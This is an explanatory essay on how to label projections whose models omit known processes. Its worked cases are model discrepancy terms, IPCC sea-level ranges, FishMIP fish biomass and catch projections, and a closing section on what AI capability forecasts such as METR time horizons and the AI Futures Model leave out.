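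O'Hagan explains that for any value of *β*, some curve *δ* makes the model match reality perfectly, so observations alone cannot separate a wrong parameter from a missing process, however much data there is. Separating them requires prior knowledge of the discrepancy. For the machine, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan assumed that friction has no effect at zero effort and that losses grow with effort. Realistic assumptions of this kind let them recover the true efficiency. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) reports that this version performs well, but that its strong quantitative conditions on how the discrepancy changes are not easy to obtain.

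*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends a discrepancy term when the differences between data and a fitted model form a smooth or correlated pattern. That rule is sensible for an engineer who can test a component across its working range, but it is unreliable for a process that was weak in the past and may be strong in future, because the past differences can look like noise. An author who knows that such a process is missing should consider a discrepancy term even if the hindcast is excellent.

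For a long projection, then, the discrepancy has to come mostly from judgement. Suppose that specialists expect evolution to reduce the fish decline by 3 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2. If that effect is independent of the model's other errors, the averages add and so do the variances:

centre = 15 − 3 = 12

standard deviation = √(1.8² + 2²) = 2.7

The 90% range is now 7.5% to 16.5%. Unlike lowering the confidence label, adding the discrepancy term moves the centre of the range as well as widening it. If evolution offsets a proportion of the loss instead of a fixed number of percentage points, a larger loss produces a larger offset, so the range narrows slightly to about 8% to 16%.

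The result depends heavily on the two judged numbers. An author who centres the discrepancy on zero because it seems neutral is assuming that the omitted process is equally likely to raise or lower the outcome, which is wrong for evolution.

### Allow for the argument to fail

Some findings concern a single event, such as the collapse of a stock, and have a probability instead of a range. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound,

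P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

This equation has the same form as the earlier one for a negligible process, but here "not A" covers every way the argument could fail, including arithmetic errors and processes nobody has thought of.

Suppose that a model gives a 5% chance that a spawning stock will fall below its safe limit by 2040. The model leaves out large swings in the survival of young fish, and specialists think there is a 60% chance that its structure is adequate anyway. If it isn't, they put the chance of a fall below the limit between 5% and 50%. Then

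lower end = 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 5%

upper end = 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.50 × 0.4 = 23%

At the upper end, 3 percentage points come from the model and 20 from the possibilities it omits. Refining the model's estimate from 5% to 4% would change the answer by less than one point. The specialists would do better to study how much the survival of young fish matters.

Keeping the other two judgements fixed and changing only the model's result gives:

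| Probability from the model | Probability after allowing for failure |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2–20% |
| 5% | 5–23% |
| 50% | 32–50% |
| 95% | 59–77% |

Every range is 18 points wide, but the correction matters most when the model's probability is extreme. A model probability of about 1 in 1,000 has almost no influence on the first row. In a more extreme example from Ord and colleagues, the chance of a catastrophe given in a report is one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million.

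To estimate P(A), they suggest considering the theory, the model and the calculation separately. Two of their examples involve missing processes. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. They understood the relevant theory but left reactions involving lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat loss that it was 20 to 40 million years old, without allowing for radioactive heating, which nobody knew about then. A reviewer could have found the lithium-7 omission by checking the model against known physics, but could not have found Kelvin's omission that way.

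Ord and colleagues also looked for base rates. One statistical estimate suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. This is a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because a seriously flawed paper may never be retracted. It is also much too low for a projection already known to omit something important.

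Ord and colleagues count a model as adequate if it predicts the relevant features at the required precision, even if some of its details are wrong. P(A) therefore depends on the finding. The fish model might have a 95% chance of being adequate for "biomass will fall" and a 50% chance for "biomass will fall by at least 12%".

A second argument narrows the range if it fails independently of the first. Suppose the history of similar stocks also suggests a 5% chance of a fall below the limit, and this reasoning also has a 40% chance of failing. The chance that both arguments fail is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so the range narrows from 5–23% to 5–12%. But if the second argument is another fish model with the same omission, the two fail together and the range stays at 5–23%.

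The method's weakness is P(X | not A). Ord and colleagues concede that both unsound-argument terms are very difficult to estimate, and that this one is harder. Estimating it means judging how likely X is if the best available account is wrong, without knowing how it is wrong. If the main worry is a named process, specialists can at least imagine a model that includes it, but for processes nobody has thought of, they have only the record of past surprises.

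### Publish a second range from expert elicitation

An author who doesn't want to mix well-supported model results with speculative judgements about a missing process can publish two ranges, one from the models and one that includes the process. Climate scientists arrived at this method for sea level after trying others.

The IPCC (2007) acknowledged in its Fourth Assessment that ice-sheet models lacked some of the processes behind the rapid thinning then occurring at the edges of Greenland and Antarctica. Its sea-level projections included a constant contribution from the recent acceleration in ice flow but left out any further acceleration. The IPCC stated this omission in the table's heading, "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". For the highest emissions scenario, the range was 0.26 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s. The IPCC added that the upper ends of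 its ranges would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 metres if ice flow increased in line with temperature, and that it could not rule out larger increases.

According to RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, some news reports misunderstood the projection despite the heading and announced that the IPCC had cut it from 88 centimetres to 59. The new figure was lower partly because it covered less.

By the Fifth Assessment, there was enough research for *Sea Level Change* (Church, Clark and colleagues, 2013) to include rapid changes in ice flow. For one middling scenario and the same period, the range rose from 0.21–0.48 metres to 0.40–0.76 metres, so most of the new range lay above the old one. The largest part of the increase came from the ice-flow changes that the 2007 range had left out. The two ranges are not strictly comparable, because only the later one was given as a likely range.

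Church and colleagues lowered the label on their 5–95% range to "likely", as Collins and colleagues had for temperature, but they had only medium confidence in it. They gave no "very likely" range because they could not robustly quantify the probability of faster ice loss. They judged that only the collapse of Antarctic ice resting on bedrock below sea level could push sea-level rise substantially above the likely range this century. They had medium confidence that such a collapse would add no more than several tenths of a metre. Published upper estimates for 2100 reached 2.4 metres.

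*Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) tried to account for what models omitted by asking specialists for estimates. In a structured elicitation, specialists typically give a low, middle and high value for each quantity, such as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. They may also answer questions with known answers, so that the organisers can give more weight to those who judge their own uncertainty well. The paper's 90% range for high emissions included a sea-level rise of more than 2 metres by 2100.

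In its Sixth Assessment in 2021, the IPCC kept the two kinds of evidence apart. It based its likely ranges only on processes it could project with at least medium confidence. For two scenarios, it also published ranges that included low-confidence processes. Those ranges drew on the elicitation and on simulations by DeConto and others of ice-cliff collapse. In such a collapse, floating ice shelves break up and expose cliffs so tall that they fail under their own weight, exposing more cliffs behind them.

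The table compares the results for very high emissions. The scenarios and starting dates differ slightly.

| Assessment | What the range includes | Sea-level rise by about 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | No further acceleration of ice flow | 0.26–0.59 m |
| 2013 | Rapid changes in ice flow (likely, medium confidence) | 0.52–0.98 m |
| 2021 | Processes with at least medium confidence (likely) | 0.63–1.01 m |
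| 2021 | Low-confidence processes as well | 83rd percentile 1.6 m, 95th percentile 2.3 m |

The IPCC combined the sources for the last row in a probability box, or p-box, to keep the disagreement between methods visible. Each end of the combined range is the most extreme value from any method. Suppose the fish model's 90% range is a decline of 12–18%, and an elicitation that allows for evolution gives 5–16%. The combined range is 5–18%. The chance of an outcome inside it is at least 90% whichever source is right, so nobody has to weight the sources.

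Later work shows why it helps to keep the low-confidence range separate from the likely range. A 2022 study by van de Wal and others put high-end sea-level rise at up to 1.6 metres by 2100, and shifted the emphasis from unstable ice to the timing of ice-shelf collapse. In 2024, Morlighem and others simulated the loss of the ice shelf in front of Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica, and found no runaway collapse of the glacier's cliffs this century. If that result holds, the simulations behind part of the low-confidence range will need revision, but the likely range can stay as it is.

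Two ranges are harder to use than one. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* reviews how regional assessments and policy guidance simplify the IPCC's projections, and its findings influenced how the IPCC presented them in 2021. Some users keep the two ranges separate, such as the Hong Kong Observatory, which plots the low-confidence projection as its own grey curve. But an engineer designing a sea wall still has to choose one height, and the 95th percentile of 2.3 metres comes from evidence in which the IPCC had low confidence. An article by Horton and Grandey offers a single range instead, with a 95th percentile of 1.9 metres.

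Some specialists reject the elicited numbers. Clark and co-authors (2015), several of whom had worked on the 2013 chapter, held that nobody could yet make reliable quantitative estimates outside the likely range, and they had low confidence in conclusions from expert elicitation. Church and colleagues had already noted that expert estimates of Antarctic collapse varied widely, which they took to mean that there was no consensus.

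### Do these methods invent precision?

Clark's objection applies to all four methods because each turns a poorly understood process into a number. The invented fish projection shows how much that number can vary. The table gives the chance that biomass will fall by less than 10%.

| Method | Chance of a decline below 10% |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.3% |
| Lower the label to "likely" | 6% |
| Discrepancy of 3 points, standard deviation 2 | 23% |
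| 60% chance of an adequate model, 5–50% otherwise | 2–20% |
| Elicited range of 5–16%, treated as normal | 44% |

A critic could reject these methods on the basis of this table alone, because the four methods have produced answers from 2% to 44% and the differences come almost entirely from untested judgements.

But the objection applies even more strongly to the first row. The model's 0.3% is the most precise figure in the table, and it is correct only if evolution has no effect, which no specialist believes. Not widening a range means setting the discrepancy to zero and P(A) to one. Those are judgements too, but authors seldom have to defend them because they don't write them down. The 2007 sea-level projections show the practical consequence. The IPCC had good scientific reasons for not putting a probability on faster ice loss, and newspapers quoted the range that left it out.

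The objection is right about how authors should treat the results. The *Discussion* in the documentation for the statistical package mogp-emulator warns that a discrepancy has no "true" value and is better viewed as a useful tool for representing a complicated difference. An author who reports a 23% chance should therefore also publish the expected effect of evolution (3 points) and the standard deviation (2) that produced it, and show how the chance changes with them. If the expected effect is 1 point instead of 3, the chance falls to about 7%.

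The IPCC's broad likelihood terms can reduce some of the false precision. The 5–23% chance of the stock falling below its safe limit lies entirely within "unlikely", which covers 0–33%, so the specialists can use that word without defending the exact endpoints. But if they cannot agree which row of the table is most reasonable, they need a term that covers 0.3% to 44% for the chance that biomass will fall by less than 10%. The IPCC's 2019 special report has one, "more unlikely than likely", but it covers everything below 50%, so readers learn very little from it. The specialists would do better to publish the model's range as a conditional finding and show the elicited range beside it.

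## Label projections of fish biomass and catch

Most global projections of life in the sea come from the Fisheries and Marine Ecosystem Model Intercomparison Project (FishMIP), which research groups set up in 2013 to run their models on the same inputs and compare the results. In its 2021 projection, the total weight of animals in the ocean falls by about a fifth this century if emissions stay very high. The models leave out evolution, fishing and much of what happens near coasts, so the projection is a good case for the labelling steps.

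### From emissions to fish

Tittensor, Novaglio and colleagues (2021), in *Next-generation ensemble projections reveal higher climate risks for marine ecosystems*, made the projection in five steps:

1. They chose two emissions scenarios, one with strong cuts and one with very high emissions.
2. Two Earth system models, one American and one French, simulated the ocean's temperature, currents and chemistry up to 2099 under each scenario.
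3. The same two models calculated the growth of plankton, the small drifting organisms that feed almost everything else in the sea.
4. Nine fish models took monthly values from a grid with cells one degree across, about 100 kilometres at the equator, and calculated the weight of marine animals in each cell. Most of these models also cover invertebrates.
5. The team averaged the runs and expressed the result as a percentage change from the 1990s. All nine fish models used the French data and seven also used the American data, which made 16 runs for each scenario.

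No run included fishing, and the models counted all marine animals, including those people don't eat. The finding therefore covers total animal biomass in an unfished ocean and does not directly estimate catches.

| Scenario | Older climate simulations | Newer climate simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Strong emissions cuts | about −5% | about −7% |
| Very high emissions | about −16.5% | about −19% |

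The projections behind these averages vary widely. *Disentangling diverse responses to climate change among global marine ecosystem models* (Heneghan, Galbraith and colleagues, 2021) notes that the older projections for high emissions ranged from no change to a 35% fall. The average projections for low and high emissions were only about 15 percentage points apart, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of scenario.

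The smaller spread with the newer simulations is a poor reason to raise a confidence label. Under high emissions, the American model projects a 5–10% fall in plankton growth and the French model projects a rise of similar size. Tittensor and colleagues warn that pooling these opposite signals could make uncertainty appear to have fallen when it has not. When the fish models are run with the same Earth system model, their projections differ about as much as before.

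The averages also hide regional changes. With the newer simulations, the projection changed from a decrease to an increase in 15% of grid cells, and from an increase to a decrease in 14%. Projections for the Arctic changed from a mixture of gains and losses to gains almost everywhere. In the subtropical gyres, the large, slow circular currents of the open ocean, about half the fish models projected an increase and the rest a decrease.

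### Why the fish models disagree

To find the causes of the spread, Heneghan and colleagues ran eight fish models on data from one Earth system model, in which the sea surface warmed by 3.2°C between 1950 and 2100. They ran each model without climate change, with warming only, with changes in plankton only, and with both.

| What changed | Change in animal biomass by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Warming only | −35% to +3% |
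| Plankton only | −17% to +15% |
| Both | about −30% to +3% |

Much of the disagreement about warming comes from how the models feed their fish. Animals in warmer water burn energy faster and need more food. Three of the models limit the food supply to what the plankton produce, so the same production supports fewer animals, and these models had the largest losses, from 13% to 35%. Four others let fish feed on a stock of plankton whose size the Earth system model has already fixed. In the sea, that stock would change according to

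d*B*/d*t* = *P* − *C*

where *B* is the plankton biomass, *P* its growth and *C* the amount that larger animals eat. Suppose that plankton grow by 100 units a month and fish eat 100. If warming raises the fishes' appetite to 110, the stock should shrink by 10 units a month until food runs short. In these four models it cannot shrink, so the fish receive 10 units a month that nothing produced. This free food offsets much of the cost of warming. The four models projected anything from a 7% loss to a 3% gain, and Heneghan and colleagues think this kind of model tends to understate the damage.

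The eighth model follows more than 1,200 species as they move to stay at their preferred temperatures. Under warming, its tropical seas lose 60–100% of their animals, and its cold seas gain 60% or more. The tropical losses occur partly because the model includes no species from even hotter water that could replace those that leave.

Two of the models use identical formulas for the effect of temperature, yet warming reduced biomass by about 7% in one and about 35% in the other. They differ in how effects on individuals add up across an ecosystem, so better measurements of how heat affects an individual fish would not remove all of the difference between projections. Projections for large animals also differ. Warming raised the biomass of animals at least 30 cm long by 15% in one model and cut it by more than 10% in another. Many fisheries depend on fish of that size, so catch is harder to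 project than total biomass.

### What the models leave out

The table lists the main omissions and their likely effects on the projected decline.

| Process | Treatment in the nine models | Likely effect of including it |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution of heat tolerance | Absent | Smaller decline |
| Evolution of earlier breeding and smaller bodies | Absent | Larger fall in catch |
| Fish depleting the plankton | Absent | Larger decline in models with a fixed plankton stock |
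| Marine heatwaves | Long-term trends only | Little change to a much larger decline |
| Loss of oxygen | In two models | Larger decline |
| Acidification | In one model | Larger decline |
| Detailed food webs | Simplified | Often a smaller decline |
| Upwelling, river nutrients and shallow water | Poorly represented | Either direction |
| Changes in fishing | No fishing | Either direction |

Evolution appears twice because it can soften a decline or make it worse. The invented fish projection assumed that evolution could only soften a decline, which is reasonable for heat tolerance. But natural selection favours fish that leave more offspring, which are not necessarily the fish that give the largest catch. When warm water kills more fish early, those that breed young and small are more likely to breed at all. In March 2026, Craig White of Monash University and co-authors published a model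 of this process in *Science*. According to Mother Jones' *Warming oceans and waterways threaten a key human protein source* (2026), the model raises the expected loss of fishery yield at 2°C of global warming from 14% to 22%, and the loss reaches up to 30% under high emissions.

The team checked the model against the life histories of nearly 3,000 species. Atlantic salmon and Baltic cod have already become smaller and begun to mature earlier, but fishing can also favour early breeding, so those trends do not show how much of the change is due to warming. Although the result comes from one model, it is enough to keep an author from claiming that leaving out evolution makes catch projections too pessimistic.

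*Projecting Impacts of Marine Heatwaves and Their Effects on Long-Term Changes* projects that heatwaves add almost nothing to the long-term loss if animals resist them fully, but could make it up to twice as large if resistance is low. Oxygen and acidity made little difference to the global total in the models that Heneghan and colleagues tested. But they caution that experiments increasingly show such stresses amplifying one another, and that the models may be too simple to reproduce this.

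Models with more detailed food webs often project smaller effects from warming, because a species harmed by heat may gain when its predators or competitors are harmed more. Eddy and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the global models overestimated the observed damage from Europe's 2003 heatwave. They also note that global models represent water shallower than 50 metres poorly and omit the small-scale currents that bring nutrients to coasts, where many important fisheries operate.

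Fishing needs more care because its effect on the percentage of biomass lost to climate change is easy to confuse with its effect on how much biomass there will be. *Global ensemble projections reveal trophic amplification of ocean biomass declines* (Lotze, Tittensor and colleagues, 2019) found that fishing did not substantially alter the effects of climate change. That finding is about the percentage lost, and the biomass that remains still depends on fishing. Suppose fishing holds biomass at 60% of its natural level today. If fishing stayed the same, a 19% climate loss would reduce biomass to 49%. If lighter fishing would otherwise have let it recover to 70%, the same climate loss would leave it at 57%, only slightly below today's level. A finding about the actual ocean therefore needs a stated assumption about fishing.

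### Tests against past catches

Rynne, Novaglio and colleagues (2025) ran the first standardised test of FishMIP models against historical data in *A skill assessment framework for the Fisheries and Marine Ecosystem Model Intercomparison*. Only two of the nine global models, BOATS and EcoOcean, had simulated past catches in both rounds of the project. BOATS groups animals by body size, and EcoOcean simulates a food web with information on 3,400 species. The team compared both with a reconstruction of world catches from 1950 to 2014.

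| Fish model and ocean data | Correlation | Average factor of error | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOATS, American | 0.98 | 1.57 | −3.99 |
| BOATS, French | 0.95 | 1.51 | 0.50 |
| EcoOcean, American | 0.92 | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| EcoOcean, French | 0.92 | 1.41 | 0.22 |

Efficiency compares a model's errors with the natural variation in the data:

efficiency = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of recorded catches)

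A perfect model has an efficiency of 1, and a model that does no better than repeating the average catch every year has an efficiency of 0. BOATS with American data had the best correlation and the worst efficiency, because it followed the trend closely but greatly overestimated the catch.

The high correlations are weak evidence that the models capture the effects of climate. World catches rose steeply until the mid-1990s, mainly because fleets grew and improved. EcoOcean takes fishing effort as an input, and BOATS assumes that technology makes fish steadily easier to catch. A model could therefore reproduce the rise while getting the effect of warming wrong. The test was also not fully independent, because the BOATS team had adjusted the model's starting effort before the second round to match another reconstruction of catches. At the global scale, that reconstruction differs little from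 the test data.

Scores improved between the two rounds, partly because the test period changed from 1971–2005 to 1950–2014. Recorded catches varied about twice as much over the longer period, so the same error gave a higher efficiency score. The efficiency of EcoOcean with French data rose from −2.36 to 0.22, although its typical error grew by just under 1%. BOATS with American data did become more accurate, with its typical error falling by 83%.

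Results for individual regions were weaker. In the first round, the median correlation between modelled and recorded catches was near zero. The median rose in the second round, but the correlation stayed negative in polar regions, where modelled catches tended to rise as recorded catches fell.

A better test is under way. *Detecting, Attributing, and Projecting Global Marine Ecosystem and Fisheries Change* (Blanchard, Novaglio and colleagues, 2024) describes new FishMIP experiments that use finer-resolution ocean data, river nutrients and a common record of fishing effort. Modellers will simulate the past with and without fishing and compare the results with catches and, in some regions, with trawl surveys. They are also working towards a simulation of the past without climate change, which would help separate the effect of warming from that of fishing.

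Fish surveys provide some evidence independent of the models. Chaikin, Araújo and González-Trujillo analysed data from 1993 to 2021 on 33,990 fish populations in the Mediterranean, North Atlantic and northeast Pacific. They linked each additional 0.1°C of warming per decade to a 7.2% decline in biomass, as Common Dreams reported in *Ocean Warming Drives 'Deeply Concerning Loss of Marine Life,' Study Shows* (2026). This supports the direction of the FishMIP projections, although the surveys cover a limited part of the ocean, and people fish heavily in much of it.

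### Where regional models disagree

In the comparison by Eddy and colleagues, all the global projections with the newer climate simulations showed a decline, but only 8 of the 12 regional ones (67%) did. That percentage is not the probability of a decline, because four of the 12 regional projections came from models of Cook Strait and Australia's East Bass Strait that respond to plankton growth but not to temperature. Six of the other eight show a decline.

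Both remaining increases come from one model of the Southern Benguela, off South Africa, but a second regional model of the same waters projects large losses. The table compares regional models with the global average for three seas. The North Sea results use the older climate simulations.

| Sea and regional model | Ocean data | Regional model | Global models |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Sea | American | −8% | −24% |
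| North Sea | French | −78% | −64% |
| Eastern Bering Sea | American | −68% | −9% |
| Eastern Bering Sea | French | −74% | −35% |
| Southern Benguela, Atlantis | American | −21% | −12% |
| Southern Benguela, Atlantis | French | −49% | −12% |
| Southern Benguela, Ecopath | American | +1% | −12% |
| Southern Benguela, Ecopath | French | +20% | −12% |

On average, the regional models projected smaller losses than the global models, but in the eastern Bering Sea they projected much larger ones. An author therefore cannot correct a global projection for local use just by reducing the projected loss. The regional models have the advantage of being fitted to local surveys and catches, but many include fewer effects of climate. Ma, Huse and colleagues (2026), in *Global Marine Fishery Stock Productivity Under Climate Change*, estimated the past productivity of 710 stocks and also found pronounced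 differences between stocks and between regions.

### The IPCC's labels for fish

The IPCC's 2019 special report on the ocean projected that catch potential would fall by 20.5–24.1% by the end of the century under high emissions, and gave the broader finding medium confidence. The label seems fair for a substantial decline, but the range is much too narrow. It is 3.6 percentage points wide, while projections of total biomass, which is easier to project, had differed by 35 points. The report's map of catch potential averages two fish models, so the range probably reflects the difference between those two. White's figure of up to 30% with evolution is outside the range.

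A reader could easily take "medium confidence" as a judgement on the range itself. Separate labels for the direction and size of the projected change could have prevented this, as could reporting the range as conditional on fish not evolving.

The IPCC labelled the maps in the same report more carefully. It shaded areas where models disagreed about the direction of change, which on the biomass map meant that more than three of ten projections differed from the rest. The Arctic and Antarctic had no shading, but the IPCC gave their projections low confidence in the caption because it is difficult to model several interacting pressures and the ecosystem's responses to them.

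This was the right decision, since agreement among models is weak evidence about processes they all represent badly. The shading rule is also easy to pass. If coin tosses set the direction of each projection, an area with ten projections would escape shading 34% of the time, and two models on the catch map would agree half the time.

The confidence labels rose little afterwards. Blanchard and colleagues report that the IPCC's next assessment, in 2022, gave FishMIP projections low to medium confidence. By then the ensemble had more models and newer climate simulations, but it still left out evolution. The update had also reversed the projected direction of change in 29% of the ocean's grid cells.

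### Four findings relabelled

The findings below all assume very high emissions and compare the 2090s with the 1990s. The labels are judgements, and a reasonable author could move any of them by one level.

| Finding | Label |
|---|---|
| Total animal biomass in an unfished ocean will be lower. | High confidence |
| It will be at least 10% lower. | Medium confidence |
| Unfished animal biomass in the North Sea will be lower. | Low confidence, with no level for the size |
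| Catch potential in the Arctic will be higher. | Low confidence |

#### Global direction: high confidence

The main doubt is whether fish could adapt to heat well enough to prevent any decline. The plankton-only runs by Heneghan and colleagues are a rough test of this, because removing the direct effect of warming is equivalent to letting every species adapt to it perfectly. Six of the eight models still lost biomass because there was less food. In the other two, biomass rose by 10–15%, but adaptation would have to cancel roughly 60–75% of warming's direct effect to prevent a decline. Adaptation on that scale across most species is unlikely within a few decades, and including several other omitted processes would make the decline larger.

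The direction of change alone warrants more confidence than the IPCC's "medium", a label that also had to cover the size of the change. Models with quite different structures agree on the direction, survey data point the same way, and the basic mechanism is simple, because animals that burn energy faster need more food. Very high confidence is harder to justify, because one of the eight models projected a 3% increase when warming and plankton changed together, nobody has a global record of fish biomass to test the models against, and the FishMIP runs depend on only two Earth system models.

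#### Global size: medium confidence

The average projection is a 19% decline, so the omitted processes would have to cancel nearly half of it to make the finding of "at least 10%" wrong. Heat tolerance and richer food webs might do that together, but heatwaves and the depletion of plankton would make the decline larger. Nobody has measured any of these effects well enough to give the finding a probability.

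The best argument for "high" is the observed effect of warming. Eddy and colleagues report a loss of about 5% for each degree of global warming in the FishMIP models, which roughly matches the average of estimates from real fisheries. At that rate, 2°C of warming after the 1990s would cause a 10% loss, and this scenario has considerably more warming than that. Some of the mildest projections also come from models in which fish eat food that the modelled ecosystem doesn't produce.

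One could argue for "low" because the models disagree about basic theory. Two of the eight that Heneghan and colleagues tested did not reach a 10% loss even before any of the omitted processes were added. The global models also overestimated the effects of the 2003 heatwave, so they may be too sensitive to warming. "Medium" is a compromise, and it applies only to the 10% threshold. The 19% figure should appear with the spread beside it, described as the average of models without evolution or fishing.

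#### The North Sea: low confidence

All four North Sea results in the table show a decline, but the declines range from 8% to 78%. The regional model takes only plankton growth from the Earth system models. Plankton growth falls by 6% and animal biomass by 8% with data from the American model, compared with 53% and 78% with data from the French one. Almost all of the difference therefore comes from two ocean models that represent shallow water badly, and much of the North Sea is less than 50 metres deep. A modest error in nutrient supply could cancel an 8% decline.

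This is the closest decision of the four. The regional model leaves out the direct effect of warming, and adding it would probably deepen the decline. The global models include warming, and their smallest average loss is 24%. An author who gives more weight to those results could defend "medium". But the evidence comes from one regional model and the older climate simulations, and with the newer simulations the projected direction changed in many parts of the ocean. An author who thinks the error in nutrient supply can't be bounded should assign no level.

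That last argument does hold for the size of the decline. The author should report both results without ranking them and explain that they depend on plankton growth. A manager also needs to know that the finding covers all animals in an unfished sea, and so cannot be used to set a quota for cod.

#### Arctic catch: low confidence

There are good reasons to expect more fish in the Arctic. Species are moving towards the poles, and the newer FishMIP projections show biomass rising almost everywhere in the region. A conference abstract on catch projections reported higher confidence in Arctic increases than in changes elsewhere. If agreement between models were enough to set the label, the projected Arctic increase would get at least "medium" confidence.

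However, the models have performed poorly in the region. When Rynne and colleagues tested them, their output correlated negatively with past polar catches, and the older climate simulations gave a mixture of gains and losses. A separate model of the Barents Sea, north of Norway and Russia, shows how a projected gain could become a loss. In *Ecosystem Recovery to Historical Targets Becomes Unattainable Under Modelled Fishing and Climate* (2025), the unfished biomass of both bottom-living and plankton-eating fish declines over the century. When the modellers held nitrogen at its recent level and let the rest of the climate change, the biomass of bottom-living fish rose by 48% and that of plankton-eating fish by 22%. An increase in Barents Sea fish therefore depends on a nutrient supply that may not last.

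Recent increases in biomass are also weak evidence. Chaikin and colleagues found that biomass at the cold edge of a species' range could rise by up to 176% in warm years and heatwaves, but these gains were temporary. Managers who raise quotas in response could cause a collapse when temperatures return to normal.

An author can assign the finding low confidence rather than withhold a level, even though the sign of the change depends on a nutrient supply that the models project poorly. Oceanographers can measure nitrogen and tell which way it would shift the result, so they can judge the support for the finding as weak. The finding is also important enough to report at low confidence, because governments and fishing companies may invest in Arctic fleets based on the projected gains. The traceable account should name nitrogen as the quantity to watch.

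## Find what AI capability forecasts leave out

People forecast AI capability by extending a trend in test scores, by simulating the research that produces better systems, or by asking forecasters for a date. Each method leaves out different things.

| Method | Main omission | Likely effect of including it |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend | Research feedback growing stronger | Earlier date |
| Extending a trend | Work that is hard to specify or score | Later date |
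| Simulating research | Shortages of data, political limits and unforeseen delays | Mostly a later date |
| Asking forecasters | Any stated mechanism | Unknown |

A respondent who answers "2047" may have allowed generously for research feedback or never thought about it. The date alone doesn't show which, so nobody can correct it for an omission without asking the respondent how they reached it.

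Most forecasts of every kind leave out politics. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that politics and economics increasingly determine how AI develops, and that forecasters have predicted these less accurately than technology.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known trend. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, that a computer can score, and time skilled people on them. AI agents then attempt each task several times. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve of the form

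*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon at 50% success, and *β* sets how steeply success falls. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

*h*₈₀ = *h* × 0.25^(1/*β*)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when *β* is 1, and a sixteenth when *β* is 0.5. A finding about time horizons therefore has to include the success rate. It should also include the type of task, because an eight-hour horizon on METR's tasks does not mean that a system can do any eight-hour job.

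The technology writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that METR's 80% horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to 4 hours in early 2026. The 4-hour figure is for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic.

The growth rate is less certain than the chart's straight line suggests. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave doubling times for the horizon of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the figure for 2025 at roughly 3.5 months. Over two years, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 42 with a 135-day doubling time and about 116 with a 3.5-month doubling time.

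For newer models, forecasters often convert a different score into a time horizon. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number, and about five points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That estimate deserves less confidence than a measurement because it assumes that the past relation between the index and the time horizon still holds for models far more capable than those METR tested.

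### What the AI Futures Model simulates

Adding research feedback to a forecast can move its date a long way. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra used the growth of computing power to estimate when AI would match human abilities. Tom Davidson's 2023 version added the feedback, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 also includes research feedback, but it moved the date for full coding automation three to five years later, mainly because its designers now assumed less feedback in the early years. The assumed strength of a process can therefore matter as much to a forecast as whether the model includes it.

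The model simulates a loop. Programming work and computing power produce experiments. Research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting their results, determines how much progress each experiment yields. That progress raises effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Higher effective compute improves the AI systems' programming and research taste, and the loop repeats.

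The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, a system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the December version of the forecast, the forecaster chose the time horizon such a system would need, and the model calculated how much effective compute it would take to reach that horizon. In an August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that nobody knows what time horizon is needed, or whether any finite one would be enough.

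The second stage concerns research judgement and ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The date depends on how fast AI research taste improves with capability, and on how much more progress a top human researcher makes than a median one from the same experiments. The forecasters' median estimates of that ratio range from 4 to 4.35.

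After that, AI systems do the research, and the outcome depends on whether they improve faster than new ideas become harder to find. This stage leads to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every task, and then to superintelligence. No company has been in this position, so there is no past period to test this part of the model on. In August, the forecasters added a delay they had left out, which is the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms. This made very fast progress in the last stage less likely.

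The authors name several other gaps themselves.

| Process | Treatment in August 2026 | Likely effect of including it |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of training data | Improves in proportion to algorithms | Probably a later Automated Coder |
| AI systems' reliability and alignment | Counted only through past gains in productivity | Possibly a later Automated Coder |
| Automated chip design and production | Absent | Faster progress after the Automated Coder |
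| Research steps that cannot overlap | Simplified | Slower progress after the Automated Coder |
| Deliberate slowdowns | Excluded by assumption | Later dates throughout |

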